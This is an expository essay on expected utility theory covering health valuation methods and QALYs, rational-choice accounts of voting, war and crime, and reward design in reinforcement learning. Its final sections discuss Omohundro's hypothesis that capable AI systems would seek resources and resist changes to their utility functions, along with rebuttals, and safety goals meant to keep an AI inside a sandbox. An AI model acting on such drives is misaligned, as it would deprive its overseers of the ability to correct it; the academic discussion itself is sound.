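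One of the most serious problems appeared in the same year, in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*. McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky (1982) asked people to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiotherapy. The participants were 238 patients with other chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians. Some were told the chances of living after each treatment, and others the chances of dying. In all three groups, surgery was substantially more attractive to those told the chances of living.

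A 90% chance of surviving an operation is the same as a 10% chance of dying from it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory treats the two descriptions as one lottery, so any utility function must give them the same score. Choosing differently depending on the description is a more basic failure than the one Allais found, because his subjects faced different gambles. The physicians made this error despite their medical training.

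More people also chose surgery when the researchers named the treatments, and when they gave life expectancies instead of the chances of surviving to various dates. These effects are easier to defend, because people may know things about surgery that the figures leave out, and a life expectancy doesn't show the risk of dying on the operating table. The effect of giving the chances of living instead of the chances of dying can't be defended this way, because only the wording changes. That effect also casts doubt on the 1978 measurements, since a patient's aversion to early death may depend partly on how the interviewer words the question.

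### Three methods, three answers

Researchers can also value health without gambles. In the time trade-off, which George Torrance and colleagues developed for health care, a person might say how many healthy years are as good as ten years with asthma. If she says six, the utility of living with asthma is 6/10 = 0.6. With a rating scale, she marks where asthma falls on a line from death to perfect health.

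Morimoto and Fukui (2007), in *Utilities Measured by Rating Scale, Time Trade-off, and Standard Gamble*, collected 993 measurements from 164 studies. The standard gamble tended to give the highest values and the rating scale the lowest, as in these averages:

| Condition and respondents | Standard gamble | Time trade-off | Rating scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate angina, healthy volunteers | 0.903 | 0.832 | 0.718 |
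| Severe angina, healthy volunteers | 0.707 | 0.555 | 0.354 |
| Kidney failure with haemodialysis, patients | 0.522 | 0.566 | 0.548 |

The figures for dialysis break the pattern, though they combine studies of different patients, whose time trade-off values ranged from 0.39 to 0.81.

The choice of method matters a great deal when a health service compares costs. Curing moderate angina for ten years gains 0.97 QALYs by the standard gamble, 1.68 by the time trade-off and 2.82 by the rating scale. A £30,000 cure would therefore cost about £31,000 per QALY by the standard gamble but under £11,000 by the rating scale.

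The values also depend on whom researchers ask. Patients with a condition usually give it a higher value than other people do. In one study of breast cancer, patients gave the highest values and healthy medical staff gave the lowest. Patients may have learned to live with the disease, or healthy people may exaggerate how bad it is. Either way, using patients' own values makes a cure look less worthwhile.

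### Why does the gamble give higher values?

The usual explanation was that people value each extra year less than the one before. The woman with the square-root utility gives 0.7 in the standard gamble but 0.49 in the time trade-off, because she would accept 4.9 healthy years in place of ten with asthma. If this were the whole explanation, the standard gamble would be right and the time trade-off would be too low.

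Bleichrodt (2002), in *A new explanation for the difference*, pointed out that the gamble could then never fit people's preferences worse than the time trade-off. Yet several studies had found that it did. He argued that the ways in which people depart from expected utility distort both methods:

| Source of error | Effect on standard gamble | Effect on time trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Extra years count for less and less | None | Too low |
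| People weight probabilities unevenly | Usually too high | None |
| Losses count for more than gains | Too high | Too high |
| People focus on whatever they are asked to adjust | Could go either way | Too high |

People tend to underrate probabilities above about 35%, and most answers to the standard gamble are well above that. If 70% feels like 55%, someone who needs a 70% chance of a cure to accept the gamble is giving her condition a utility of 0.55 rather than 0.7.

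Loss aversion raises the answer further. Someone who takes life with asthma as her starting point sees full health as a gain and death as a loss. Because she weighs the loss more heavily than the gain, she demands a better chance of a cure. In the time trade-off, she sees the years she gives up as a loss and so gives up fewer of them. She also has to answer in years, which draws her attention to length of life and makes her more reluctant to give up any.

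In the time trade-off, some errors push the value up and another pushes it down, so they may roughly cancel out. That would explain why the method fits people's preferences better, but it is a weak reason to trust the method, because the errors may not be equally large for a mild illness and a severe one.

### Correcting the answers

In 2001 Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed using prospect theory to interpret people's answers and expected utility to choose treatments. They argued that expected utility is still the right standard for making such choices, but that answering a question is a form of behaviour, so economists should analyse the answers with the theory that best describes behaviour.

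Suppose the woman with asthma again answers 70%, and write u for the true utility of her condition. A cure is a gain of 1 − u and death is a loss of u. If w⁺ and w⁻ are the weights she gives to the chances of gains and losses, and λ is the extra weight she gives to losses, her indifference means that

w⁺(p) × (1 − u) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × u.

Solving for u gives

u = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p)].

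With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, the 70% chance of a cure has a weight of 0.53, the 30% chance of death has a weight of 0.33, and λ is 2.25. The corrected utility is 0.42, so ten years with asthma count as 4.2 QALYs instead of seven.

This calculation assumes that she takes life with asthma as her starting point. Lipman and colleagues acknowledge that some people may start from full health instead. Asthma and death are then both losses, so λ cancels out and the same answer of 70% gives a corrected utility of 0.67. The correction can therefore be large or almost nothing, depending on a starting point that the interviewer can't see.

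Lipman and colleagues tested the idea by measuring each student's weights, loss aversion and utility for years of life separately. For one mild condition, the standard gamble gave an average value of 0.750 and the time trade-off gave 0.665. Correcting for each student's measurements changed these averages to 0.506 and 0.492, and the remaining differences for all three conditions could have been due to chance. A clear gap remained when they used standard formulas for the curves instead of each student's own measurements.

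Agreement between the two methods is encouraging, but both could be wrong by the same amount. The condition involves slight problems with walking and everyday activities, and it is hard to believe that these make life only half as good as full health. The Dutch national value for it is 0.876. Of the 97 students, 29 also answered inconsistently, giving a better condition a lower value than a worse one.

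### Whose preferences are these?

The correction assumes that a person has true preferences that satisfy the axioms, and that loss aversion and uneven weights only distort her report of them. If a surgeon offers the woman who answered 70% an operation with a 60% chance of a cure, she will refuse it. But her corrected utility for asthma is 0.42, so expected-utility theory recommends the operation. A surgeon who followed the theory would be telling her that she wants a gamble she has just turned down.

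Bleichrodt can reply that she would accept if she understood how fear of loss and a poor feel for probabilities were influencing her. That may be true, and a doctor could find out by explaining the correction and asking her again. But she might answer that she is attached to the life she has and risking it is worse than never having had it. Most of the students who broke the independence axiom in Slovic and Tversky's experiment kept their choices after reading the arguments. Lipman and colleagues avoid the issue by declining to call loss aversion irrational, but then they need another reason to remove it from the values.

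People may also have no settled preference to recover. Johnson, Steffel and Goldstein (2005) observe that formal methods depend on people having clear and stable preferences, although the treatment they recommend often varies with how researchers ask. Someone who has never thought about exchanging years of life for better breathing may work out an answer during the interview, and may give a different answer to a different question. In that case, the correction makes her answers agree without bringing them closer to a preference she already held.

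### What NICE does

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises England's National Health Service on which treatments to fund. It uses patients' answers to a questionnaire, not their choices between gambles. As NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) explains, the questionnaire, called the EQ-5D, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A table of values based on interviews with the public then converts each set of answers into a utility.

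The newest version of the questionnaire has five levels for each topic, which makes 3,125 possible states of health. For *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, Rowen, Mukuria, Nathan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults across the United Kingdom, mostly by video, using the time trade-off. Each person valued ten states. The interviews covered 102 in all, and a statistical model supplied values for the rest. The worst state has a value of −0.567 in this value set, which means the public considers it worse than being dead.

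These values replace a set from the early 1990s. NICE confirmed the change on 27 August 2026, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), an article for the British pharmaceutical industry's trade association.

The new values are higher for nearly all states, and the increase is larger for the more severe ones. Suppose a treatment moves patients from a state with an old value of 0.4 to one with an old value of 0.8, and the new values are 0.6 and 0.85. The treatment's yearly gain falls from 0.4 to 0.25. But an extra year of life in the worse state now counts as 0.6 instead of 0.4, so the measured benefit of drugs that extend the lives of sick people rises.

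In a sample of 39 past decisions, NICE found that the cost per QALY of cancer drugs fell by a median of 12%. For drugs that treat other conditions without extending life, such as migraine and psoriasis, it rose by a median of 59%. The drugs themselves work as well as they did before. A migraine drug that used to cost £25,000 per QALY could now cost nearly £40,000, which is above NICE's current threshold of £25,000 to £35,000.

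NICE still requires values that come from choices, which rules out rating scales. But people answering time trade-off questions choose between lengths of life with no risk involved, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't justify treating their answers as utilities. The answers count as utilities only if each year of life is worth as much as the one before. Economists use expected utility at a later stage, when they multiply the QALYs from each possible result of a treatment by the probability of that result and add up the products. With thousands of patients, this average is a good guide to the total QALYs, though whether a health service should maximise that total depends on the case for adding up different people's good.

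Researchers still use the gamble itself in more specialised work. Feeny, Furlong and Torrance (2018), in *What were they thinking when providing preference measurements for generic health states*, studied its use in valuing the Health Utilities Index, a rival questionnaire from Canada. Researchers in Britain chose it for *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, which concerns people with brain tumours. They considered its theoretical basis the strongest of the choice-based methods. They also thought that, because the seizures are short and come and go, people would find it easier to consider a risk than to trade away days of life.

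## Does expected utility explain voting, war and crime?

Researchers who apply expected utility to voting, war and crime usually borrow the formula and estimate the utilities and probabilities themselves, from sources such as election forecasts, military alliances and court records. Political scientists studying a war that began in 1870, for example, can't ask the governments involved to choose between gambles, as health economists can ask people to do.

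### Why does anyone vote?

Voting takes time, and a single vote almost never decides a large election. Riker and Ordeshook (1968), in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, set out to resolve a paradox: theorists who wanted to explain politics by rational choice had concluded that voting is irrational. William Riker and Peter Ordeshook wrote the reward R that a citizen gets from voting as

R = PB − C + D.

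B is how much more she gains if her preferred candidate wins than if the other one does, and P is the probability that her vote changes the result. C is the cost of voting, such as the time it takes. D is the satisfaction she gets from voting itself, mainly from doing her duty as a citizen. She votes if R is positive.

The first term comes from comparing two lotteries. If her candidate wins with probability q when she stays home and q + P when she votes, voting raises her expected utility by P × B.

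In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) estimated P a week before the 2008 American presidential election. They multiplied the probability that a voter's state would be necessary for victory by the probability that the state's vote would be tied in that case. Their estimate was about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, and 1 in 60 million for the average American voter.

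Suppose the average voter values her candidate's victory at $10,000 and the time it takes her to vote at $5. PB is then a sixtieth of a cent. For PB to match the $5, she would have to value the victory at $300 million, or $50 million if she lived in New Mexico. Without D, hardly anyone should vote, but she will if her sense of duty is worth more to her than her time.

If our only evidence that D exceeded C is that she voted, saying that it did only restates that she voted. But explaining voting by D needn't be circular, just as explaining eating by hunger isn't, because we can find out whether people are hungry without watching them eat. Researchers can ask people before an election whether they feel a duty to vote, then check afterwards who did. If the answers predict who votes, D is a real explanation, but it uses little of expected-utility theory. She gets D and bears C whoever wins, so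 weighing them involves no lottery.

The formula also has difficulty explaining why turnout would be higher in close races. P is six times as large in New Mexico as in an average state, but that difference adds less than a tenth of a cent to the reward for voting. If people vote more in close races, they may be overestimating P, the parties may be campaigning harder, or a close race may strengthen their sense of duty.

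The first term can also be made large enough to matter by letting B include other people's gains. *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues that in an election with a single count, the chance of casting the deciding vote can't be much lower than one divided by the number of voters, unless the result is a foregone conclusion. A larger electorate makes a decisive vote less likely, but more people then benefit from it. Suppose the better president would be worth $100 to each of 300 million Americans. The total is $30 billion, and a 1-in-60-million chance of that is worth $500. Someone who cares about a stranger's dollar only a hundredth as much as her own would value that chance at $5, enough to cover the cost of voting.

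This account treats voting as similar to giving to charity, but it explains voting less well in states where one party is sure to win. Before the 2016 election, Gelman (2016) put P, the chance of casting the deciding vote, between 1 in a million and 1 in 5 million in the most competitive states, but told people in Oklahoma and Wyoming to forget about affecting the electoral college. He still recommended voting there, because one vote might decide who wins the national popular vote or change the winner's rounded percentage from 50 to 51. It is hard to believe that a rounded percentage is worth billions of dollars to the country, so duty is a simpler explanation of why many people in those states vote.

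### States as gamblers

Bueno de Mesquita (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory of International Conflict*, proposed that states start wars only if they expect to gain from them. He did not claim that every state that expects to gain will start one. He developed the theory in *The War Trap* (1981), which treats each state as a single decision-maker with one set of utilities.

The Entropic Thoughts blog post *War* summarises how the book measures these utilities. Countries with similar alliances probably want similar things, so the book uses the correlation between two countries' alliances, from −1 to 1, to measure how much each likes the other's policies. The winner of a war gains as much as if the loser had adopted all of the winner's alliances, and the loser suffers the reverse. The probability of winning depends on each side's population, metal production, fuel consumption and military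 spending, and on the distance its forces would have to travel.

Suppose two countries' alliances have a correlation of 0.4. Victory would raise this to 1, a gain of 0.6, and defeat counts as a loss of 0.6. If the first country has a 70% chance of winning and nobody else joins in, its expected utility for war is 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.24, so it might attack. Without third parties, expected utility is positive only when the chance of winning is above one half, so a weaker country should never attack a stronger one. But if the stronger country enters an alliance that others dislike, a weaker neighbour may attack it in the hope of their support.

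One odd implication of the full theory is that close allies should be more likely than bitter enemies to fight each other, because relations between allies can only get worse and a quick intervention may prevent this. Entropic Thoughts reports that wars between allies have been more common, and mentions American and Soviet interventions in allied countries during the Cold War.

According to the same summary, countries that started wars had a positive expected utility for war 76% of the time, compared with 14% for countries that did not. This is a large difference for such crude measurements. But powerful countries have positive scores against most others, so the rule that the strong attack the weak might do nearly as well. In *War and Expected-Utility Theory* (1984), Harrison Wagner argued that the theory does not follow from its stated assumptions. He also thought that the version tested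 was more plausibly a form of a different theory, which the book claimed to have discredited.

We also have no reason to think that correlations between alliances are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. If they were, a government would find a correlation of 0.5 exactly as good as an even chance of 0 or 1, but nobody has asked a government whether it does. Without such evidence, the successful predictions support a rule for combining power and alliances, but they don't show that governments maximise expected utility.

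A further problem is that an opponent can respond to what a country does. O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, notes that some early models of nuclear strategy, including Thomas Schelling's, assumed probabilities for the enemy's moves and then chose the best strategy given those probabilities. He classes these models as decision theory, because von Neumann and Morgenstern had developed game theory to avoid such assumptions. The calculation above also omits the opponent's response. A weak country that sees an attack coming can make concessions or look for allies, so a strong country may get what it wants without fighting in the cases where war looks most profitable.

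Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman later rebuilt the theory as a game in which each side anticipates the other. According to *A universal test of an expected utility theory of war*, researchers had at first tested the most sophisticated form of this version on only 707 cases, each a pair of countries in a single year, all in Europe between 1816 and 1970.

### Why not settle?

Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that even if both sides expect to gain from fighting, that doesn't explain why they go to war. Suppose two countries dispute $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each. Any split that gives each country at least $31 leaves both better off than fighting would.

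The same reasoning works for other odds and costs. Let the territory in dispute have size 1, let A win a war with probability p, and let c_A and c_B be the two sides' costs of fighting. War is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. If A gets a share x peacefully and B gets the rest, both prefer this to war whenever

p − c_A < x < p + c_B.

Both costs are positive, so this range always contains some values of x. To explain a war, we therefore need to know what prevented the two sides from agreeing on one of them.

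Fearon finds two answers convincing. The first is that each side knows things about its own army and resolve that the other doesn't, and has a reason to lie about them. A country's boast of strength may be true, but a weak country would boast too. If each side is certain it would win the $100, each values war at $80, and no split can satisfy both. The second is that a country may be unable to make a promise others can rely on. If a neighbour is growing stronger, for example, fighting now may be better than accepting its promise not to demand more later.

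He is less convinced by a third explanation, that some things can't be divided. Two princes can't both be king of Spain, but countries can pay each other compensation or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done with construction contracts. Powell (2006) went further and showed that a range of acceptable bargains exists even when the prize is indivisible. In the example, tossing a coin for the whole $100 is worth $50 to each side on average, compared with $30 for war, though it is hard to make the loser hand over the prize.

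Fearon's argument is more useful than Bueno de Mesquita's for understanding a particular war, because historians can use it to examine what each side knew and which promises it could trust. But the argument predicts less. Once a war has begun, anyone can find something that one side knew and the other didn't, so historians also need evidence that this private information prevented an agreement.

### Risk-averse about what?

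Fearon assumed that states are not risk-seeking, so they would take half of a disputed territory rather than an even chance of all or nothing. O'Neill (1998), in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*, objects that such statements are often meaningless. To call someone risk-averse, we must compare a gamble with its average payoff, and we can calculate an average only if equal steps on the scale stand for equal amounts of something. Money and territory meet this condition, but the usual mixture of security, prestige and domestic support does not.

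Even with a proper scale, whether someone is risk-averse or risk-seeking can depend on which scale we choose. In an example adapted from O'Neill, a woman invests $10,000 for ten years, and her utility for an annual interest rate i is i^1.5. She prefers an even chance of 10% or 20% to a certain 15%, so she is risk-seeking about interest rates. The two rates would leave her with $25,937 or $61,917, an average of $43,927. She would rather have that average for certain than take the gamble, so the same preferences make her risk-averse about money.

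Bueno de Mesquita's original theory put defeat, peace and victory at equal distances on a scale. If a leader's utilities for them are 0, 0.55 and 1, she counts as risk-averse, because her utility rises less from peace to victory than from defeat to peace. If an analyst adds a narrow defeat between defeat and peace, with a utility of 0.2, and again spaces the outcomes equally, the rises are 0.2, 0.35 and 0.45, and the same leader counts as risk-seeking.

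Historians who use these terms less formally often call a leader risk-seeking for choosing the riskier option, but a risk-averse leader will also gamble if the prize is good enough. O'Neill suspects that hindsight influences these judgements, because writers have mostly applied the label to decisions that went badly. He remarks that one might find a study of Kennedy's failed invasion at the Bay of Pigs, but not one of the successful blockade of Cuba. He suggests comparing leaders with each other instead. If two leaders face similar choices, the one who needs a higher chance of success before acting is more risk-averse.

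Fearon's main conclusion can still hold despite this criticism. A lottery that gives A the whole territory with probability p offers both sides the same odds as a war, without the costs. Both should therefore prefer the lottery, whatever their attitude to risk, if they trust each other to accept the result.

### What deters a burglar?

Gary Becker applied expected utility to lawbreaking. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility is greater than that of spending the time and resources on something else. Criminals don't need unusual motives on this view, only different costs and benefits. If an offence brings an income of Y, and the offender has a probability p of conviction and a punishment equivalent to losing f, its expected utility is

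EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y).

Increasing either the chance of conviction, p, or the severity of the punishment, f, makes crime less attractive. Many judges believed that p matters more than f, and two studies of seven kinds of serious crime in the United States seemed to support them.

Becker showed that if offenders are deterred more by a higher chance of punishment than by a proportionally higher fine, they are risk-seeking. A 20% chance of a $5,000 fine and a 10% chance of a $10,000 fine both cost an offender $1,000 on average, but the second is riskier. An offender who is deterred more by the first therefore prefers the riskier gamble.

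To derive this in general, we can increase p and f by 1% each and compare the effects. The increase in p lowers expected utility by 1% of p × [U(Y) − U(Y − f)]. The increase in f lowers it by about 1% of p × f × U′(Y − f), where U′(Y − f) is the value of an extra dollar to a convicted offender. The first effect is larger if

[U(Y) − U(Y − f)] / f > U′(Y − f).

The left side is the average value of the dollars that a punishment takes away, and the right side is the value of a dollar to someone who has already lost them. The average can be higher only if dollars become more valuable as income rises, at least over part of this range. The utility curve is convex there, as it is for someone who seeks risk.

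This matters for policy because police cost money and fines raise it. If offenders were risk-neutral, a government could halve the chance of conviction, double the fines and deter just as much crime at lower cost. It could repeat this until it convicted almost nobody. If offenders are risk-seeking, each such change leads to more crime. Becker also concluded that crime doesn't pay for risk-seeking offenders, meaning that the marginal offender earns less on average than he could in safer, legal work.

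Later evidence fits the judges' belief. In a 2017 review of research on deterrence, the economists Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing, and far less that it responds to the severity of punishment. But Becker's formula has to be correct for this to show that offenders like risk, and the formula assumes that a convicted thief keeps the loot.

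*Forfeiture of Illegal Gains, Attempts, and Implied Risk Preferences* shows that his conclusion fails if offenders can lose their gains or their attempts can fail. Suppose a risk-neutral burglar expects to steal $2,000 and has a 10% chance of being caught, in which case he loses the $2,000 and pays a $1,000 fine. Doubling the chance of being caught costs him another 10% of $3,000, or $300 on average. Doubling the fine costs him only $100 on average. He therefore responds more to the chance of being caught than to the size of the fine, even though he is risk-neutral.

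Prison raises the same problem that O'Neill found in studies of war. If each year in prison matters to an offender only 80% as much as the year before, a twenty-year sentence is just 11% worse for him than a ten-year one. He may seem to seek risk if we measure punishment in years, but seem indifferent to risk if we measure it in money. Offenders may also know little about sentences but notice police on the street, whose presence can prevent a crime without making anyone fear conviction.

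With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, prospect theory predicts that offenders would respond more to the size of a fine than to the chance of receiving one, even though it describes people as risk-seeking about most losses. Doubling the chance of a fine from 10% to 20% increases its weight by only 51%, while doubling the fine increases the value of the loss by 84%.

So the evidence supports the general claim that incentives affect crime, but we can't infer offenders' attitudes to risk from it. Researchers would have to measure those attitudes separately, using offenders' choices between gambles.

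### Had rational choice produced results?

In *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994), the political scientists Donald Green and Ian Shapiro argued that the approach had taught their field very little that survived careful testing. Turnout was one of their main examples. They complained that when the theory failed to predict that people vote, its supporters added terms such as D until it did.

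The journal *Critical Review* devoted a special issue to the debate in 1995. Some defenders of rational choice held that the theory should explain changes in turnout rather than its level. The theory does this better for changes in the cost of voting than for changes in the closeness of the race. If the cost rises from $5 to $6, people who value doing their duty at between $5 and $6 will stay home, but a sixfold increase in P changes the reward by a fraction of a cent. Other defenders replied that critics should offer a better theory before asking anyone to give up this one. The lack of a better theory is a fair reason to keep working on this one, but not a reason to believe its explanations.

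Walt (1999), in *Rigor or Rigor Mortis?*, made a similar charge against mathematical work on war and security. He granted that formal models expose gaps in verbal arguments, as when one showed that the more determined side need not win a nuclear crisis. But he found few new hypotheses and little careful testing, and pointed out that many games have several equilibria, so the outcome can't be predicted from the mathematics alone. *Explaining the Long Peace* lists five published replies, one of them co-written by Bueno de Mesquita, who had argued in 1985 that logical consistency is a basic requirement of any hypothesis. That requirement is compatible with Walt's demand for testing, since a theory must be consistent to be tested properly but may still be false.

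This dispute is about more than expected utility. Walt notes that simple rational-choice models need only complete and transitive preferences, and that the other von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions matter only in more complicated models. A model of how parties choose their policies can therefore fail without being evidence against the independence axiom.

The philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn argued in 1994 that rational-choice explanations are most plausible when the environment leaves people little room for choice. A firm in a competitive market has to behave roughly as if it maximised profit, whatever its managers want, or it will go bankrupt. Political parties that need votes to survive are in a similar position. A citizen who votes for no good reason loses only a few minutes, so her behaviour depends much more on her own psychology.

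Their claim explains why the same kind of model might describe parties better than voters. It also makes utility less important, since the market or the electoral system explains most of what firms and parties do. Competition may force a firm to avoid waste, but it doesn't determine how much risk of bankruptcy the firm should accept for a chance of higher profits. To predict that choice, we would still need to know the managers' attitude to risk.

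## Must an artificial agent maximise expected utility?

We have to find out a manager's attitude to risk from her choices, but engineers can decide what to train an artificial agent to do. In reinforcement learning, a common method, a program observes its surroundings at each step, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the program to increase the total reward it can expect. A chess program might receive 1 for winning and 0 at every other step.

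The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that we can think of every goal as maximising expected total reward. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both are right, solving reinforcement learning would also solve artificial intelligence.

### From utilities to rewards

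Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to be true. They treat an agent's whole history, meaning everything it has observed and done, as a single outcome. A goal is then a ranking of lotteries over histories. If the ranking satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every history h has a utility u(h), and we can define the reward for taking a step t after h as

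r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

where h·t is the history h followed by t. If the utility of an agent's history goes from 0 to 2, then to 1, then to 5, its rewards are 2, −1 and 4. They add up to 5, the utility of the whole history. An agent that maximises expected total reward therefore also maximises expected utility.

But this reward can depend on everything that has happened so far, and engineers usually want one that depends only on the latest step. Suppose a robot looks after a houseplant. Watering it once has a utility of 1, while watering it twice kills it and has a utility of 0, the same as doing nothing. The first watering should earn 1 and the second −1, even though the action is the same. If every watering earned the same positive reward, the robot would keep watering the plant indefinitely.

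Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom to exclude such cases. It requires each step t to have a number γ(t) between 0 and 1, called a discount factor. If we put t in front of two histories, the difference between their utilities must shrink to γ(t) times what it was. We can also state the axiom using only preferences. When γ(t) is 1, for example, an even chance of t·A or B must be exactly as good as an even chance of t·B or A, so it doesn't matter which history the extra step delays. Bowling and colleagues proved that a ranking satisfies all five axioms if and only if there is a reward r(t) for each step such that

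u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The houseplant example violates the fifth axiom. At the start, watering is better than doing nothing by 1, but after one watering it is worse by 1, so γ would have to be −1. Giving the robot a sensor that detects whether the soil is wet solves this, because watering dry soil and watering wet soil are then different steps, with rewards of 1 and −1.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, proved a related series of results. Each condition in this table is stronger than the one above it:

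| Condition added to the four axioms | Utility of a history |
|---|---|
| The past never changes how the agent ranks what could come next | A reward for each step, and a multiplier on everything after it |
| The past never changes how much those differences matter either | The sum of the rewards |
| Only the first and last states matter | The value of the last state minus the value of the first |

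Chess satisfies the last condition because only the final position counts, but gymnastics doesn't, because the judges score the whole routine. The plain sum in the reward hypothesis requires the second condition. Without it, an agent can satisfy the four axioms and ignore the past when ranking its options, and still have a goal that no sum of rewards can express.

### Goals that don't fit

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) mainly questions the completeness axiom. A designer who writes a reward function has to put everything the agent might bring about on one scale, including happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and breakfast, even if some of these things can't be compared.

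Other goals violate independence. Suppose a designer wants a driverless taxi to earn as much as possible while keeping its average energy use within an allowance. Route A earns £5 and uses exactly the allowance. Route B earns £10 but uses one unit more than the allowance, so the taxi should take A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the taxi takes its chosen route or route C, which earns nothing and uses one unit less than the allowance. Choosing B now keeps average energy use within the allowance and earns £5 on average, compared with £2.50 for A, so the taxi should switch to B.

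The rule is hard to defend for a single trip, because energy saved if the coin lands tails can't be used if it lands heads. But it makes sense for a fleet of taxis that share one energy allowance. All of their trips take place, so energy saved on one can be used on another. The trips are therefore complements, like Samuelson's left and right shoes, and the designer should apply the axioms to the fleet's results as a whole.

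Abel and colleagues also write that independence rules out risk-sensitive goals. This is true of caution about total reward. An agent can still be cautious about money if each extra pound brings it less reward than the last, but it then has to keep track of how much money it has earned.

Designers can specify goals in other ways, but with trade-offs. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of specifying goals in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* and found that many can express goals that others can't. They argue that none is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. A designer may therefore choose ordinary rewards because they are practical, even if they don't quite fit her goal.

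### A safety goal that nothing outweighs

Continuity implies that a small enough risk of disaster is acceptable for a modest gain. A designer may not want an agent to reason this way. In 1954, the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that if we drop continuity and keep the other three axioms, utility becomes a list of numbers. We compare the first numbers, then the second numbers only if the first are equal, and so on.

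Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, applied this to agents with one unsafe outcome, where any gamble that risks it, however slightly, is worse than every gamble on safe outcomes alone. Two numbers are then enough to rank the options. The agent compares options first by the probability of staying safe and, if these are equal, by expected utility given that it stays safe.

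Suppose a warehouse robot can move 5 parcels with no risk to anyone, or a million parcels with a one-in-a-billion chance of crushing a worker, and it moves the 5. We could try to reproduce this choice with a single utility number by counting each parcel as 1 and subtracting a large penalty for an accident. The penalty would have to be about a million billion. But the robot would then choose the million parcels if the chance of an accident fell to one in ten million billion, because the expected penalty would be 0.1. Whatever penalty we choose, some risk will be small enough for the robot to accept.

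But nearly every plan carries some risk, and two plans seldom carry exactly the same risk, so the second number will hardly ever matter. The robot would give up a million parcels to reduce the chance of an accident from two in a billion to one in a billion, and if it could remove the risk by standing still, it would never move. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that such goals are suitable only when trade-offs are unacceptable, which may be uncommon. They suggest using them to keep an AI system inside a sandbox, a closed environment for running software. This use is more promising if many of the system's plans carry no risk of escape, because the system can then choose among them by their usefulness.

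### Would a capable agent correct itself?

Designers can therefore build agents that violate the axioms. Some writers on AI safety have argued that a sufficiently capable agent would come to obey them, because violating them leaves it worse off.

The standard example is the money pump that Maurice's circular preferences exposed him to. An agent that rents computer servers could lose money the same way if it would pay $1 to swap a server in Dublin for one in Paris, $1 to swap the Paris server for one in London, and $1 to swap the London server for the one in Dublin. After three trades, it would have the server it started with and $3 less.

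In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that an AI system able to change its own program would try to remove inconsistencies in its preferences, because they waste resources it could use for its goals, and would end up maximising expected utility. He also expected it to acquire resources, which are useful for almost any goal, and to resist changes to its utility function, because a different function would lead it to do less of what it currently values. If he is right, we can predict some dangerous behaviour without knowing the system's goals.

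The money pump is not enough to establish this argument's conclusion. An agent that foresees all three trades can refuse the first. The example also rules out only circular preferences, but preferences can violate transitivity without being circular. For instance, an agent might prefer Dublin to London and London to Paris, but have no preference between Dublin and Paris.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* sets out a more basic objection from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. Whatever an agent does, some utility function ranks its actual history above every other. A robot that only twitches maximises expected utility if a history of constant twitching has a utility of 1 and every other history has a utility of 0. The agent that lost $3 may also be maximising its utility, if it values swapping servers. So even if capable agents must maximise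 the expected utility of *something*, we can't conclude that they will seek resources or pursue goals in any ordinary sense.

The reward hypothesis can be made trivial in the same way. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that if a goal is simply a fixed rule of behaviour, a reward of 1 for following the rule and −1 for breaking it always expresses that goal.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts that the objection is technically sound but argues that it overlooks an important connection between coherence and goals. One way to connect them is to limit what utility can depend on. If it depends only on the server's location and the agent's money, no utility function that increases with money can justify paying $3 to end up with the same server. But the axioms don't impose this limit, so we need separate evidence that an agent cares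 about results rather than its own history, such as evidence that its developers trained it to get results.

The researcher Katja Grace defends a weaker claim than Omohundro's in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021). She argues that coherence arguments show a pressure towards pursuing goals but don't guarantee that an agent will pursue them. This is plausible for an agent that already cares about certain results, because it can see that it is giving up something it values for nothing. It is less plausible for the twitching robot, which loses nothing it values.

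### Getting by without complete preferences

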